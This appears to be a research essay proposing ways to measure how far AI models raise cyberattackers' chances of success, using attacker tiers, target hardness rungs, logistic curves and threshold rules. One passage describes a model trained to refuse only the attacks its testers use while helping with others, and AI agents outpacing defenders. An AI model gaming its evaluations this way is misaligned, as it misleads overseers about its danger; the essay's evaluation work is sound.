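The US cybersecurity agency CISA has a maturity model for "zero trust", an approach in which no user or device is trusted just for being inside the network. The model has four stages (traditional, initial, advanced and optimal) for each of five areas: identity, devices, networks, applications and data. Agencies largely judge their own progress. An agency may be advanced on identity but traditional on devices, and averaging the two would hide the weakness in devices, which an attacker is most likely to exploit.

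A control can also be present but useless. Wetzels and colleagues inspected 45 families of industrial products from ten large manufacturers and found at least one trivial flaw in every family, although 74% of the products held some security certificate. Many certifiers check only that a feature exists. They might confirm that a product asks for a password without noticing that the check happens on the user's computer, where an attacker can skip it. Of the devices examined, 78% did not use cryptographic signatures to check that firmware updates were genuine.

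This is strong evidence that certificates overstate security, but weaker evidence about IEC 62443 itself, because the 74% includes other schemes and the certificates could be at the lowest level. A newer evaluation method for components, iTeh Standards' *CLC/IEC TS 62443-6-2:2025* (2025), may help because it includes design evaluation and security testing as well as document review. The Common Criteria's seven assurance levels have a similar limit, and *How to Quantify the Security Level of Embedded Systems?* (2021) states that they "do not measure security itself".

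### Measured effort

Laboratories rate safes by trying to break into them. For the American TL-15 rating, testers attack the door with hand tools and portable power tools, and the safe passes if they cannot get through in 15 minutes. TL-30 allows 30 minutes and adds tools such as power saws. TRTL-30 adds cutting torches, and the TXTL ratings add explosives. The clock runs only while the tools are working on the safe, and the testers can study its construction beforehand. The rating therefore specifies a time, a set of tools and a skilled crew, and doesn't depend on what real burglars have managed.

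*Assessing Cyber-Physical Security in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) scores the computer defences of water utilities in a similar way. It rates each protection from 1 to 3 on the skill, tools and time an attacker needs, then multiplies the three ratings. A protection that needs great skill (3), ordinary tools (1) and moderate time (2) scores 6. So does one that needs little skill (1), moderately special tools (2) and a long time (3). An AI model that supplies skill would undermine the first protection far more than the second, so a grid should keep the three ratings separate. The ratings are also judgements about effort, not measurements from timed break-ins.

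Companies already hire testers to attack their networks, so real break-ins can be timed. But the time measured for the first break-in would greatly overstate the difficulty of later ones. An attacker who spends two months finding a flaw in a popular program can then use it on thousands of customers in minutes, whereas a burglar who opens one TL-30 safe still needs about as long to open the next.

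Like Common Criteria scores, safe ratings go out of date as tools improve, but an old rating can still serve as the baseline.

### Active defenders

Defenders of a computer network succeed if they detect and expel an intruder before he reaches what he came for. Suppose a company's team takes four hours to do this. An intruder who needs eight hours fails, while an AI agent that needs one hour succeeds. Speed is therefore a form of uplift that a list of installed controls would not show.

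The way to test how well a company responds to intrusions is to have hired attackers break in without warning and to record how long the security team takes to notice and contain them. Asking only whether the company has a security team is misleading, because alerts may go to a mailbox that nobody reads at night.

AI tests have begun to include some opposition. *PACEbench* (2025) varies how hard a flaw is to exploit, how complex the surrounding network is, and whether defences such as a web application firewall (a filter that blocks suspicious requests) are present. A filter is easier to reproduce than a human team but can't investigate or change its plan. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) pitted AI agents against each other in contests where each side attacked and defended. Twelve of the 23 contests were draws, and attack and defence performed comparably under realistic operating constraints. The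 researchers also recommend their own agent software to defenders. Contests between agents are little evidence of how a tired human analyst would perform overnight.

Many security professionals think monitoring would stop much of what people fear from AI agents. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dismissed a warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, partly because the warning "assumes no monitoring". This is expert opinion about a forecast, but it is a good reason to include monitoring in the hardness scale, where researchers can test the claim.

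### Trying RAND's levels on a hospital and a bank

Some of RAND's measures work just as well outside AI companies, while others depend on what model weights are like.

| RAND's measure | Hospital | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication and prompt updates (SL1) | Carries over, though manufacturers control updates to many scanners and pumps | Carries over |
| Valuable data on central servers only (SL2) | Partly: scanners, laboratories and other clinics hold records too | Mostly, for the main ledger |
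| Outside reviews and physical security keys (SL2) | Carries over | Carries over |
| Insider-threat programme and two independent layers (SL3) | Carries over, at a high cost for a large and changing staff | Carries over |
| Software that lets staff use the data but not copy it (SL3) | Poorly: a doctor has to read the whole record | Partly: a clerk needs one account at a time |
| Hardware cap on outgoing data (SL4) | Slows only the theft of large files such as scans | Doesn't stop false payments |
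| Encryption during processing (SL4) | Keeps records secret but not available | Keeps accounts secret but not correct |
| Isolated network (SL5) | Possible for a radiotherapy machine, not for the whole hospital | Possible for backups, not for payments |

The cap on outgoing data shows the difference most clearly. If the hardware lets out one gigabyte a day, stealing two terabytes of weights would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Stealing a 20-kilobyte summary for each of a hospital's 500,000 patients would take ten days, because the summaries total only 10 gigabytes. A false payment order is smaller still, and a cap low enough to block it would also block the bank's real payments.

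The purpose of the attack matters too. RAND's 2024 study covers theft but not attacks on integrity (changing data) or availability (making a system unusable). A ransomware gang can close a hospital by encrypting its files without stealing any. A hospital could complete RAND's SL3 list and still have no tested backups and no way to treat patients while its computers are down. A bank also needs checks that catch false transfers, such as a second person's approval.

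*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the 2026 draft built on RAND's top level, covers integrity and availability. Many of its measures would also suit a bank's most sensitive rooms, including graded staff vetting, double doors that stop anyone slipping in behind an employee, two-person approval for critical operations and checks on suppliers. The draft presents its controls as additions to a US government catalogue that high-security organisations already use. Its "weight enclaves" are much more specific to AI. They are isolated areas, each in a single building, that hold the weights and have a physical limit on how much data can leave. Any larger transfer has to travel on encrypted storage devices.

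RAND's lower levels therefore carry over fairly well, with additions for recovery and fraud, but the upper levels carry over much less well. Calling a bank "SL4" could mean that it has a data cap it doesn't need, or that someone judged it safe from intelligence agencies, and the second meaning brings back the circularity.

### A scale of five rungs

A usable scale can take observable controls from CMMC, timed exercises from the testing of safes, and separate grades for separate areas from IEC 62443. In the version below, H stands for hardness. The time limits are proposed starting values, not derived from data, and should change if better evidence appears.

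| Rung | Known flaws fixed within | Logins | Layout | Watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **H1: unpatched and unwatched** | No limit | Passwords alone | One open network | Nobody reads the alerts |
| **H2: maintained** | 30 days | Second proof of identity for remote logins | Backups kept apart | Staff read alerts in working hours |
| **H3: maintained and watched** | 14 days | Second proof for every login; physical keys for administrators | Critical systems in their own zone | Day and night; team contains a test intruder within 24 hours |
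| **H4: hardened and actively defended** | 3 days | Physical keys for all staff | Two independent layers around critical systems | Team contains a test intruder within one hour |
| **H5: isolated and actively defended** | 3 days, using checked storage devices | As H4, plus a second person's approval for changes | No network connection to the outside | As H4, including tests with a planted insider |

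A target is on the highest rung for which it meets every criterion. A hospital that fixes flaws within 14 days but has nobody monitoring its systems at night is on H2. The firewalls in the early 2026 campaign were on H1, because their login pages were open to the internet and protected by weak passwords. A company could replace "reasonably hardened" in its threshold with "H3", so that an auditor would know which criteria to check.

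The definitions of the target levels don't refer to attackers, so the scale doesn't determine in advance which attackers will fail at each level. An OC3 syndicate might usually beat H3, or an OC2 professional might usually fail at H2. The matching numbers have no special meaning, and the cells where attacker and defence are evenly balanced have to be identified by measurement.

Taking the lowest column grade can be unfair to some targets. A factory may run twenty-year-old software on a controller with no connection to anything else, and the rule would grade it H1 even though an outsider would struggle to reach the controller. The criteria for updates and logins should therefore cover only the machines an attacker can reach from their starting point. The same factory might be H4 for someone on the internet and H1 for a technician beside the controller, so a grade should state the starting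 point. Auditors should also publish all four column grades, because two H2 organisations can have very different weaknesses.

The scale suits organisations better than individual programs, because a program has no layout or security team to grade. A better measure for software is the time skilled testers need to find a new exploitable flaw, even though that work has to be done only once.

### Why a rung needs a date

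Defenders improve, partly because they use AI too. If H3 meant only "a well-run company", it might mean fixing security flaws within two weeks in 2026 and within two days in 2028. A model with the same ability would then appear less dangerous in 2028, because H3 would describe a harder target. Writing "H3 (2026)" keeps the 2026 criteria in place. If most companies later move up to H4, researchers can show this by counting how many hospitals, banks and water utilities are at each level every year.

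A target can become easier to attack even if the criteria for grading it stay fixed. Braband notes that the threat can change as soon as someone discovers a new vulnerability, so a network that met every H3 criterion one day may have a known vulnerability the next. A copy of that network kept for testing also gets easier to attack each month as researchers publish flaws in its old software. A success rate for H3 therefore needs the dates of both the criteria and the software on the test machines.

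As with the attacker tiers, the maintainers should keep the old version available when they tighten the scale. Otherwise, suppose a company promised in 2026 to act when its model gets a novice into an H3 network. If H3 meant a harder network by 2028, the company's threshold would have loosened without anyone there changing it.

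## Estimating success in each cell

Each cell of the grid needs two estimates of the chance that an operation by that class of attacker succeeds against that kind of target, one without AI and one with it. Success has to mean the same thing in both estimates, because stealing one password is much easier than emptying a database. Here it means that the attacker achieves the goal of the operation. RAND's 2024 feasibility scores can't fill the cells, since they only estimate the chance of getting closer to the target.

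Data on real attacks can fill very few cells. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted attacks for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and found that success rates by attacker and defender type are rare. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims can report only the attacks they notice. Most cells therefore have to be estimated using a model or an expert's judgement.

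### Capability against resistance

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a method companies use to estimate their losses from security failures. The Open Group, a consortium, publishes it as a standard. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines an attacker's threat capability as the force they can apply, given their time, resources and technical ability. A target's resistance strength is how much of that force its protections can withstand. A breach occurs when capability exceeds resistance, so the chance of a breach is Pr(capability > resistance).

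Analysts express attacker capability and target resistance as percentiles of the attacker population. For example, a password that defeats 80% of the people who might try to crack it has a resistance at the 80th percentile. Attackers within a group vary, as do similar targets, so the analyst enters a range for each quantity. Under The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)* standard, a computer then draws a random value from each range thousands of times and counts how often the attacker's value is higher.

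Suppose a group's capability lies anywhere from the 40th to the 80th percentile, the target's resistance lies anywhere from the 60th to the 90th, and every value in each range is equally likely. The attacker's capability exceeds the target's resistance in about 17% of draws. If AI moves the whole group up by ten percentiles, this rises to about 38%.

Percentiles can hide uplift when AI helps every attacker. If all attackers improve equally, their percentiles stay the same, but each unchanged protection stops a smaller share of them, so its measured resistance falls. An analyst who reuses last year's percentiles for both attackers and protections will record no uplift. Ranking both against the attackers of a fixed date avoids this, as a dated baseline does for attacker tiers.

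The Open Group compares resistance to the strength of a rope, which engineers can rate in pounds per square inch, but concedes that security has no equally well-defined scale of force. FAIR therefore explains why a breach happens but doesn't provide a unit for measuring the attacker's capability or the defender's resistance. FAIR also lets analysts skip comparing the two when they have counts of attempts and successes. If testers of one tier broke into 9 of 60 similar networks, 15% is a better entry for that cell than a simulated estimate.

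### A logistic curve for the whole grid

Test theory, the statistics of examinations, solves the problem of the missing unit. Nobody can measure a student's ability or a question's difficulty directly, but examiners can see who answered what correctly. They place students and questions on one line, choosing the positions that best explain the results. The chance of a correct answer is an S-shaped logistic function of the gap between the student's position and the question's.

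The same curve can describe attackers and targets. The formula below is illustrative, and its constants don't come from data:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.5(a − h) − 1.39)))

Here a is the attacker tier, from 1 for OC1 to 5 for OC5, and h is the hardness level, using RAND's SL1 to SL5. On the diagonal, where a − h is zero, the odds of success are 1 to 4, or a 20% chance, because 1.39 is roughly the natural logarithm of 4. This assumes that RAND's "likely thwart" means stopping four operations in five. Each extra attacker tier multiplies the odds by about 4.5, because e^1.5 is about 4.5.

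| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1** | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| **OC2** | 53% | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.3% |
| **OC3** | 83% | 53% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| **OC4** | 96% | 83% | 53% | 20% | 5% |
| **OC5** | 99% | 96% | 83% | 53% | 20% |

An attacker one tier above the target's level has a 53% chance of success, compared with 5% for an attacker one tier below it and 1% for an attacker two tiers below. The method fills 25 cells using two constants, which is both its appeal and a reason to distrust it.

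The estimates depend on what "likely" means. According to eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Po found that people interpret such words very differently, even with written guidance. If "likely thwart" means stopping nine operations in ten, estimated success falls to 10% on the diagonal and from 53% to 33% in the cell one tier above.

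The formula also assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, but in test results they often aren't. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, 50 hacking challenges. It solved both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. The odds of success fell sixfold from easy to medium but less than twofold from medium to hard. Either the hard challenges were only slightly harder than the medium ones or the sample was too small to tell, since one more success on a hard challenge would have made the success rate higher for hard challenges than for medium ones.

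With enough results, researchers could estimate the spacing between rungs. Suppose that, on the five-rung hardness scale defined earlier, OC2 testers break into 20% of H2 networks, 5% of H3 networks and 4% of H4 networks. Under the curve above, H3 is about one step harder than H2, but H4 is only about a sixth of a step harder than H3. The formula would then use these measured positions, and the whole numbers would only be labels.

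### Giving one tier an AI model

If an AI model makes an OC2 attacker, a single professional hacker, as effective as an OC3 syndicate, he stays in the OC2 row under the fixed-tier rule, but his chances of success become those in the OC3 row.

| OC2 attacker against | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | 53% | 83% | about 31 | 1.6 |
| **SL2** | 20% | 53% | about 33 | 2.6 |
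| **SL3** | 5% | 20% | about 15 | 3.8 |
| **SL4** | 1% | 5% | about 4 | 4.3 |
| **SL5** | 0.3% | 1% | about 1 | 4.4 |

The model gives the same help in every column, but the size of the gain depends on whether it is reported in percentage points or as a relative increase. The hacker gains twice as many percentage points against SL1 as against SL3, but his chance of success rises by little more than half against SL1 and almost quadruples against SL3. The largest gain in points is at SL2, because the curve is steepest around a 50% chance of success. An OC4 agency attacking SL1 starts at 96%, so no model could add more than four points.

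A company could therefore accurately describe the same model as adding 15 percentage points to the success rate or as making break-ins nearly four times as likely. Murray and colleagues use the ratio, which they call efficacy uplift. The point difference is more useful for counting victims, because 15 points means 15 more break-ins for every 100 attempts. The ratio is useful for noticing when a success rate that was close to zero has started to change.

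An uplift ratio gives a cell's probability of success only if the baseline is known. In biology, where researchers have run more human trials, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past results. They range from no significant effect to a 4.16-fold increase in accuracy on computer-based tasks in a study of 57 novices using AI. Applied to cyberattacks, that ratio would raise a 5% baseline to 21% and a 20% baseline to 83%, but it would raise a 30% baseline to an impossible 125%. The logistic curve avoids this problem by multiplying the odds instead of the probability.

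### Repeated attempts

An OC2 attacker has a 5.3% chance of success against SL3, before rounding. If 20 such attackers try independently, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.947²⁰, or about 66%.

AI can raise attackers' chance of at least one success in two ways. If it raises the success rate per attempt from 5.3% to 20%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 99%. If the rate stays at 5.3% but AI lets attackers make 100 attempts instead of 20, the chance is over 99%. A grid of success rates per attempt would show the first improvement but not the second, so each cell needs a stated number of attempts.

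These calculations only work if the attempts are independent, and AI makes that less likely. Twenty people using the same AI model may get much the same advice, whereas self-taught hackers will know different tricks. If the model can't find the flaw for the first person, it probably won't for the twentieth.

The effect can be large. Suppose 10% of SL3 companies have a weakness that the model can find, and each attempt against those companies succeeds 53% of the time. Attempts against the other 90% always fail. A single attempt on a randomly chosen company still has a 5.3% chance of success. But the chance that at least one of 20 attempts on the same company succeeds is only about 10%, compared with 66% in the independent calculation, because after a few tries success depends almost entirely on whether the company has the weakness.

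Now suppose the 20 attempts are on 20 different companies that all use the same file-transfer program. If the model finds a zero-day in it, it may break into all 20 in one night, and otherwise it may break into none. The average is about one break-in whether the attempts are independent or rely on a shared flaw. But 20 break-ins at once are practically impossible if the attempts are independent, while a shared flaw could make the chance as high as 5%. For the risk of a disaster, that difference matters more than the average.

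Defenders also make the outcomes of attempts depend on each other. When the vendor releases a patch, every later attempt to use the same flaw on an updated system fails. A security team that notices the third attempt can block the method before the fourth. One attempt can also make another more likely to succeed, as when one model built on another's progress in RAND's rerun. FAIR doesn't correct for any of this by default, since The Open Group assumes that FAIR's risk factors are independent.

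Researchers can avoid the assumption by measuring whole campaigns, making 20 attempts on each of many networks and recording the share of networks where at least one attempt succeeds. Repeating a test on one network is much less informative about a cell. AISI's ten attempts with Claude Mythos Preview, for example, were all on the same simulated company.

### Whole tiers or uneven help

AI may not raise an attacker by exactly one tier, although that assumption simplifies the arithmetic. It could add the same amount to everyone's ability, as a better set of tools might. Or an autonomous agent could do the whole job at its own skill level, whoever instructs it. Weak attackers would then rise to the agent's level, while attackers already above that level would gain nothing. The two patterns give very different results against an SL3 target.

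| Attacker | Without AI | Everyone rises one tier | Weaker attackers rise to OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1** | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| **OC2** | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| **OC3** | 20% | 53% | 20% |
| **OC4** | 53% | 83% | 53% |

Researchers could not tell these patterns apart by recruiting only OC2 attackers, because both patterns predict 20% for that tier. They need attackers from at least two tiers, preferably one at each end of the range.

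The evidence so far doesn't clearly favour either pattern. RAND's rerun, in which an agent solved every challenge from simple prompts, fits the last column, though only for software targets with nobody defending them. The Hack The Box competition fits neither column, because less skilled teams did worse with AI agents.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a researcher with a systems engineering background and no hacking experience who used an AI hacking framework on five competition challenges. The researcher solved four and failed the one with the lowest solve rate among contestants, one in four. This result is consistent with a higher position on the curve, but it comes from one person, and there is no record of how that person did without AI.

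Murray and colleagues come closest to comparing the tiers directly. Each of their nine scenarios pairs one of RAND's attacker tiers with a type of target, from OC1 phishing to OC5 espionage. They found no strong link between an attacker's tier and the rise in expected harm. The AI systems of late 2025 helped amateur phishing most. Successful ransomware attacks by criminal groups rose sharply against small firms but only modestly against large ones. If large firms are harder targets, moving the attackers up one tier should have increased successful attacks on them by a larger factor than those on small firms.

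These results are estimates, and for eight of the nine scenarios they came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different security experts. One human expert checked its answers. In the espionage scenario, AI lowered the expected harm, partly because the simulated experts thought it would hinder the attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which pulled down the average. This result therefore doesn't show that AI makes spies less effective.

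AI helps far more with exploiting outdated software than with bribery, so it seems safer to let the size of the rise vary by attack vector as well as by tier. The Open Group similarly notes that a network engineer may be skilled at technical attacks but hopeless at complex accounting fraud. Varying the rise by vector adds many more numbers to estimate, most of which would have to come from experts.

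### What experts can supply

Murray and colleagues show how much work estimating success takes. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. A five-by-five grid also needs 50 estimates, one without AI and one with it in each cell.

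For every estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. Jackson and colleagues name this procedure, IDEA, as one of three for collecting expert opinion, along with SHELF and Cooke's method. Cooke's method scores experts on questions whose answers the organisers already know, and gives the better scorers more weight. For a grid, those questions could be about the results of break-in tests that the experts haven't seen.

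Experts seem better suited to estimating the probability of success in each cell than to estimating total harm. In Murray and colleagues' study, they disagreed much less about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. The researchers point out that this is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. The experts' estimates can also be wrong even where they agree. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

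The simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the rise in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. A language model might therefore be a cheap way to draft a grid's success rates, as long as people check the drafts and don't use the model to estimate the number of attackers.

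Experts can also estimate success separately for each stage of an attack. Murray and colleagues asked for the chance that each stage would succeed, given that the previous one had, and multiplied the answers. If an attack has five stages and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises every stage to 90%, that figure rises to 59%. Modest help at every stage can therefore produce a large overall gain, which an expert estimating the whole cell at once might miss. But the method assumes that one failed stage ends the attack, and a persistent attacker may find a way around it.

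The Open Group recommends a test for overconfidence. Suppose an analyst is asked for a range she is 90% sure contains a cell's true value, and she answers 2% to 15%. She can either win $1,000 if the true value is in that range, or spin a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 90% sure and should widen her range. The test only helps her state her uncertainty honestly, and she may never learn the cell's true value.

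Jackson and colleagues propose combining test results with an expert's earlier estimate by treating the estimate as a small set of data, with its size depending on the expert's confidence. Suppose an expert's 5% counts as 1 success in 20 attempts. If testers then succeed in 4 of 20 real attempts, the combined estimate is 5 in 40, or 12.5%. The expert's estimate matters less as test results accumulate.

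Murray and colleagues removed unrealistic pairings, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, from their list of scenarios. That makes sense for estimating today's losses, but it would be wrong for a grid, because a threshold is partly meant to show when such a pairing becomes realistic. The cells with a baseline near zero have the least data and may matter most.

### Objections to ordinal scores

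Subtracting a hardness level from an attacker tier treats both as measurements, but they are only rankings, like the scores that Braband objected to multiplying. RAND's budgets also rise unevenly from tier to tier, so there is no reason to think the tiers are evenly spaced. If OC3 belongs at position 4 on the line, its estimated chance of success against SL2 rises from 53% to 83%.

Critics of risk matrices have argued about this kind of arithmetic for years. A risk matrix is a table that gives each danger a priority according to its likelihood and its severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox made four objections:

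- A typical matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of dangers, perhaps less than 10%, because very different risks get the same rating.
- It can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When severe dangers tend to be rare and mild ones common, it can do worse than choosing at random.
- The ratings are not a sound basis for deciding where to spend money on protection.
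- The categories need subjective judgement, so two people can rate the same danger in opposite ways.

To illustrate the second objection, suppose a company scores likelihood from 1 to 5 in bands of 20 percentage points and severity from 1 to 5 in bands of $20 million, then multiplies the scores. A 25% chance of losing $45 million scores 2 × 3 = 6. A 15% chance of losing $99 million scores only 1 × 5 = 5, although its expected loss is larger, at nearly $15 million compared with about $11 million.

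*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. People also tend to avoid the ends of the scales. In an analysis by the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard, reported by eight2late, 75% of answers on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4. A review of 30 oil-industry papers, summarised in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, found the same tendency.

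The first objection would apply to any grid that used score bands in its cells. In the example above, AI raised an OC2 attacker's chance of success against SL3 from 5.3% to 19.9%. Both figures score 1 on RAND's scale because that score covers everything up to 20%, so the grid would show no change. Yet a rise from 53% to 83% against SL1 moves the score from 3 to 5. Bands of equal width hide gains against hard targets, where detecting them matters most.

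Talbot, a risk practitioner who defends matrices, accepts most of Cox's findings but argues that they consider matrices separately from the information people put into them. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, also respond to the critics, pointing out that most of the criticism concerns the mathematics of quantitative matrices and that few people had tested how readers use them. In two online experiments with 2,699 people, readers understood a matrix better when its labels grew at the same rate as the risks, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. But a matrix was not always better than plain text.

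Probability bands that widen as the risk rises can still hide large increases. The British government's risk register uses such bands for likelihood, including 1% to 5% and 5% to 25%. The rise from 5.3% to 19.9% stays inside the second band. Each cell should therefore contain the estimated probability and its range, with any bands or colours added afterwards for quick reading.

Once the cells contain probabilities, nobody needs to do arithmetic on the tier and level numbers. The objection to subtracting them then applies only to cells filled in from the curve, which a grid should mark. Cox's last objection is harder to avoid. If one analyst puts a criminal group in OC2 and another puts it in OC3, they will read its chance of success against SL3 as 5% and 20%, a difference as large as the effect of the AI model in the example.

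## Deciding which cells mark danger

A completed grid shows how far a model raises each attacker's chance against each kind of target, but it doesn't settle which rises should trigger safeguards. A developer or regulator could use one of three rules:

- **The named-cell rule:** act when the model gives one kind of attacker a stated chance against one kind of target, for example a novice against a well-defended company.
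- **The tier-shift rule:** act when the model lets attackers of any tier perform as well as the next tier up.
- **The harm rule:** act when the extra damage from the model, added up over all the cells, passes a stated amount.

The named-cell rule needs success rates for only one cell, and the tier-shift rule needs them for most of the grid. The harm rule also needs the number of attempts and the loss from each success, and the evidence for both is much weaker.

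### A single named cell

An AI company could promise to act when its model gives a novice (OC1) a 20% chance of breaking into a well-defended company (SL3). Testers could then concentrate on that one pairing, outsiders could check the promise, and nobody would have to estimate how many criminals there are or how much they steal. On the illustrative curve for success rates, a novice has about a 1% chance without AI, so regular successes in a trial would probably not be luck.

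The rule also works for attacks that nobody attempts today. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. Nobody attempts this without AI, so an analyst has no past figure to scale up and would struggle to justify any estimate of future attempts. For a named cell, the analyst only has to estimate the chance of success if someone tries.

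A threshold set on one cell doesn't cover the harm a model does in the others. Suppose a model raises novices by exactly one tier. Their chance of success against SL3 rises from 1% to 5%, well short of the 20% threshold, but their chance against SL1 rises from 20% to 53%. If novices make 40,000 attempts a year on SL1 targets and steal $10,000 each time they succeed, the model adds about $131 million a year in losses without crossing the threshold. The company would also have kept its promise if the model helped an intelligence agency break into an SL5 system.

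A developer could follow the letter of this rule but not its purpose in several ways. It could recruit complete beginners for its trial and give them one afternoon. It could train the model to refuse the attacks that its testers use in the named cell but still help with other attacks. Or it could release a model at 19%, which the rule treats the same as a model at 1%.

### A shift of one tier

Under the tier-shift rule, a developer compares attackers in each row of the grid who have AI to attackers in the next row down who do not. If a single professional hacker (OC2) with the model succeeds as often as a criminal syndicate (OC3) without it, the model has crossed the threshold.

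This rule takes its standard from the grid, so nobody has to argue about whether 15 or 40 percentage points is "significant". It also covers skilled attackers, whom published thresholds rarely mention. A minister or a company board can easily understand a statement that one professional can now do the work of ten.

But the rule gives every step up a tier the same weight, whether it turns a hobbyist into a professional or gives a state agency the abilities of its strongest rivals. Help to an OC5 operation could never count, because there is no higher tier. The rule also doesn't account for the number of attempts, so an attacker who makes 100 times as many at the same success rate causes 100 times as many break-ins without moving up a tier.

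The rule can also overstate danger, because attackers aren't always limited by skill. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, which draws on a panel of experts, quotes one who said that spies and state attackers are generally limited by the intelligence they need for an operation, not by technical ability. A model might therefore raise an agency's scores on a cyber range but hardly change how many of its operations succeed. AI may make more difference to attackers with fewer resources. Another panellist pointed out that many small nations can't yet match today's cybercrime gangs but that AI could change this, and such newcomers may worry less about retaliation.

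A developer could avoid triggering the rule by keeping a model's uplift just short of a full tier. On the illustrative curve, a model that lifts an OC2 attacker by nine-tenths of a tier raises the attacker's chance of success against SL3 from 5.3% to 17.6%. If the rule requires a shift in every column, a model could also pass by making no difference against SL5, even if it let novices match professionals against SL1 to SL4.

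### Adding up the harm

The harm rule puts frequent cheap break-ins and rare expensive ones on one scale. It uses the N × P × h calculation of Anterola and colleagues (attempts, chance of success, harm from each success), subtracts the harm without AI, and scales the difference by how widely the developer releases the model (s). The total over all types of attack is:

Added harm = Σ s × (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

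The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. Public access through a paid online service has s = 1.

The example below uses that value and the success rates for an OC2 attacker whom AI raises by one tier. The figures for attempts and losses are invented, and the example assumes that AI changes neither.

| | SL1 targets | SL3 targets |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempts a year** | 10,000 | 100 |
| **Success without AI** | 52.7% | 5.3% |
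| **Success with AI** | 83.3% | 19.9% |
| **Extra break-ins** | about 3,060 | about 15 |
| **Loss per break-in** | $20,000 | $5 million |
| **Added harm a year** | about $61 million | about $73 million |

The 15 extra break-ins at well-defended companies do more damage than the 3,060 at poorly defended ones. But if each SL3 break-in costs $4 million instead of $5 million, total SL3 damage falls to about $59 million and the ranking flips. Two insurers could easily disagree by that much about the cost of a single incident.

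The number of attempts can matter even more. If AI also doubles the attempts on SL1 targets to 20,000, the added harm in that column rises from $61 million to about $228 million. The attackers were already succeeding about half the time, so extra attempts add more harm than a higher success rate does.

Golden Gate Institute lists reasons why harm may grow more slowly than the number of attempts. Attackers run out of easy victims, every attempt risks alerting the defender, and a group that attacks too often attracts the police. One panellist described ransomware groups seizing on a cheap new exploit and running out of vulnerable organisations to attack within a couple of weeks. If the second 10,000 attempts succeeded half as often as the first, they would add about $145 million in harm instead of $228 million.

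Anterola and colleagues worry about the opposite error. Autonomous agents could launch far more attempts than today's human attackers, so an estimate that adds only 10% or 20% to current volume might be much too low. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on how fast owners of weak systems fix them.

Developers can influence the result more under the harm rule than under the other two, because they can choose its inputs. Changing one loss figure moved the SL3 total from $73 million to $59 million. A developer could also subtract large, uncertain benefits to defenders from the harm. Expected harm can also be low even when a disaster is possible. If a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $50 billion attack, it adds only $50 million to the expected yearly harm, less than the total in either column of the example.

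### How existing risk models pair attackers with targets

Anterola and colleagues build on the nine risk models of Murray and colleagues, which pair attackers with targets as follows. "MIL" refers to levels on a US Department of Energy scale for security practices, which runs up to MIL3.

| Attacker | Attack | Target | Stated level of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1** | Email fraud that redirects invoice payments | Small and medium firms, regional banks | None |
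| **OC2** | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion | Clinics, law firms, schools | None |
| **OC2** | Phishing for logins to sell | Small and medium firms | MIL1, with some areas at MIL2 |
| **OC3** | Flooding online services with traffic | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | None |
| **OC3** | Ransomware | Firms with 75 to 250 employees | MIL1, with some areas at MIL2 |
| **OC3** | Ransomware | Firms with up to a few thousand employees | MIL2, with some areas at MIL3 |
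| **OC4** | Sabotage of control systems | Regional electricity utility | SL3 or just below |
| **OC4** | Sabotage of control systems | Electricity utility covering several states | Upper SL3 to lower SL4 |
| **OC5** | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | Aerospace and weapons contractor | None |

Murray and colleagues sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, and let the target determine the level of defence. This is reasonable for estimating losses, but it ties defence to value. The larger firms in the ransomware models are better defended, and attackers also demand about $1 million from them, compared with $100,000 from the smaller firms. The larger utility has 7 to 9 million customers and the smaller one about 500,000. If AI raises the harm more in one scenario than in its partner, it is unclear from the models how much of the difference comes from defence. A grid would need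 another pair of targets that are equally valuable but unequally defended.

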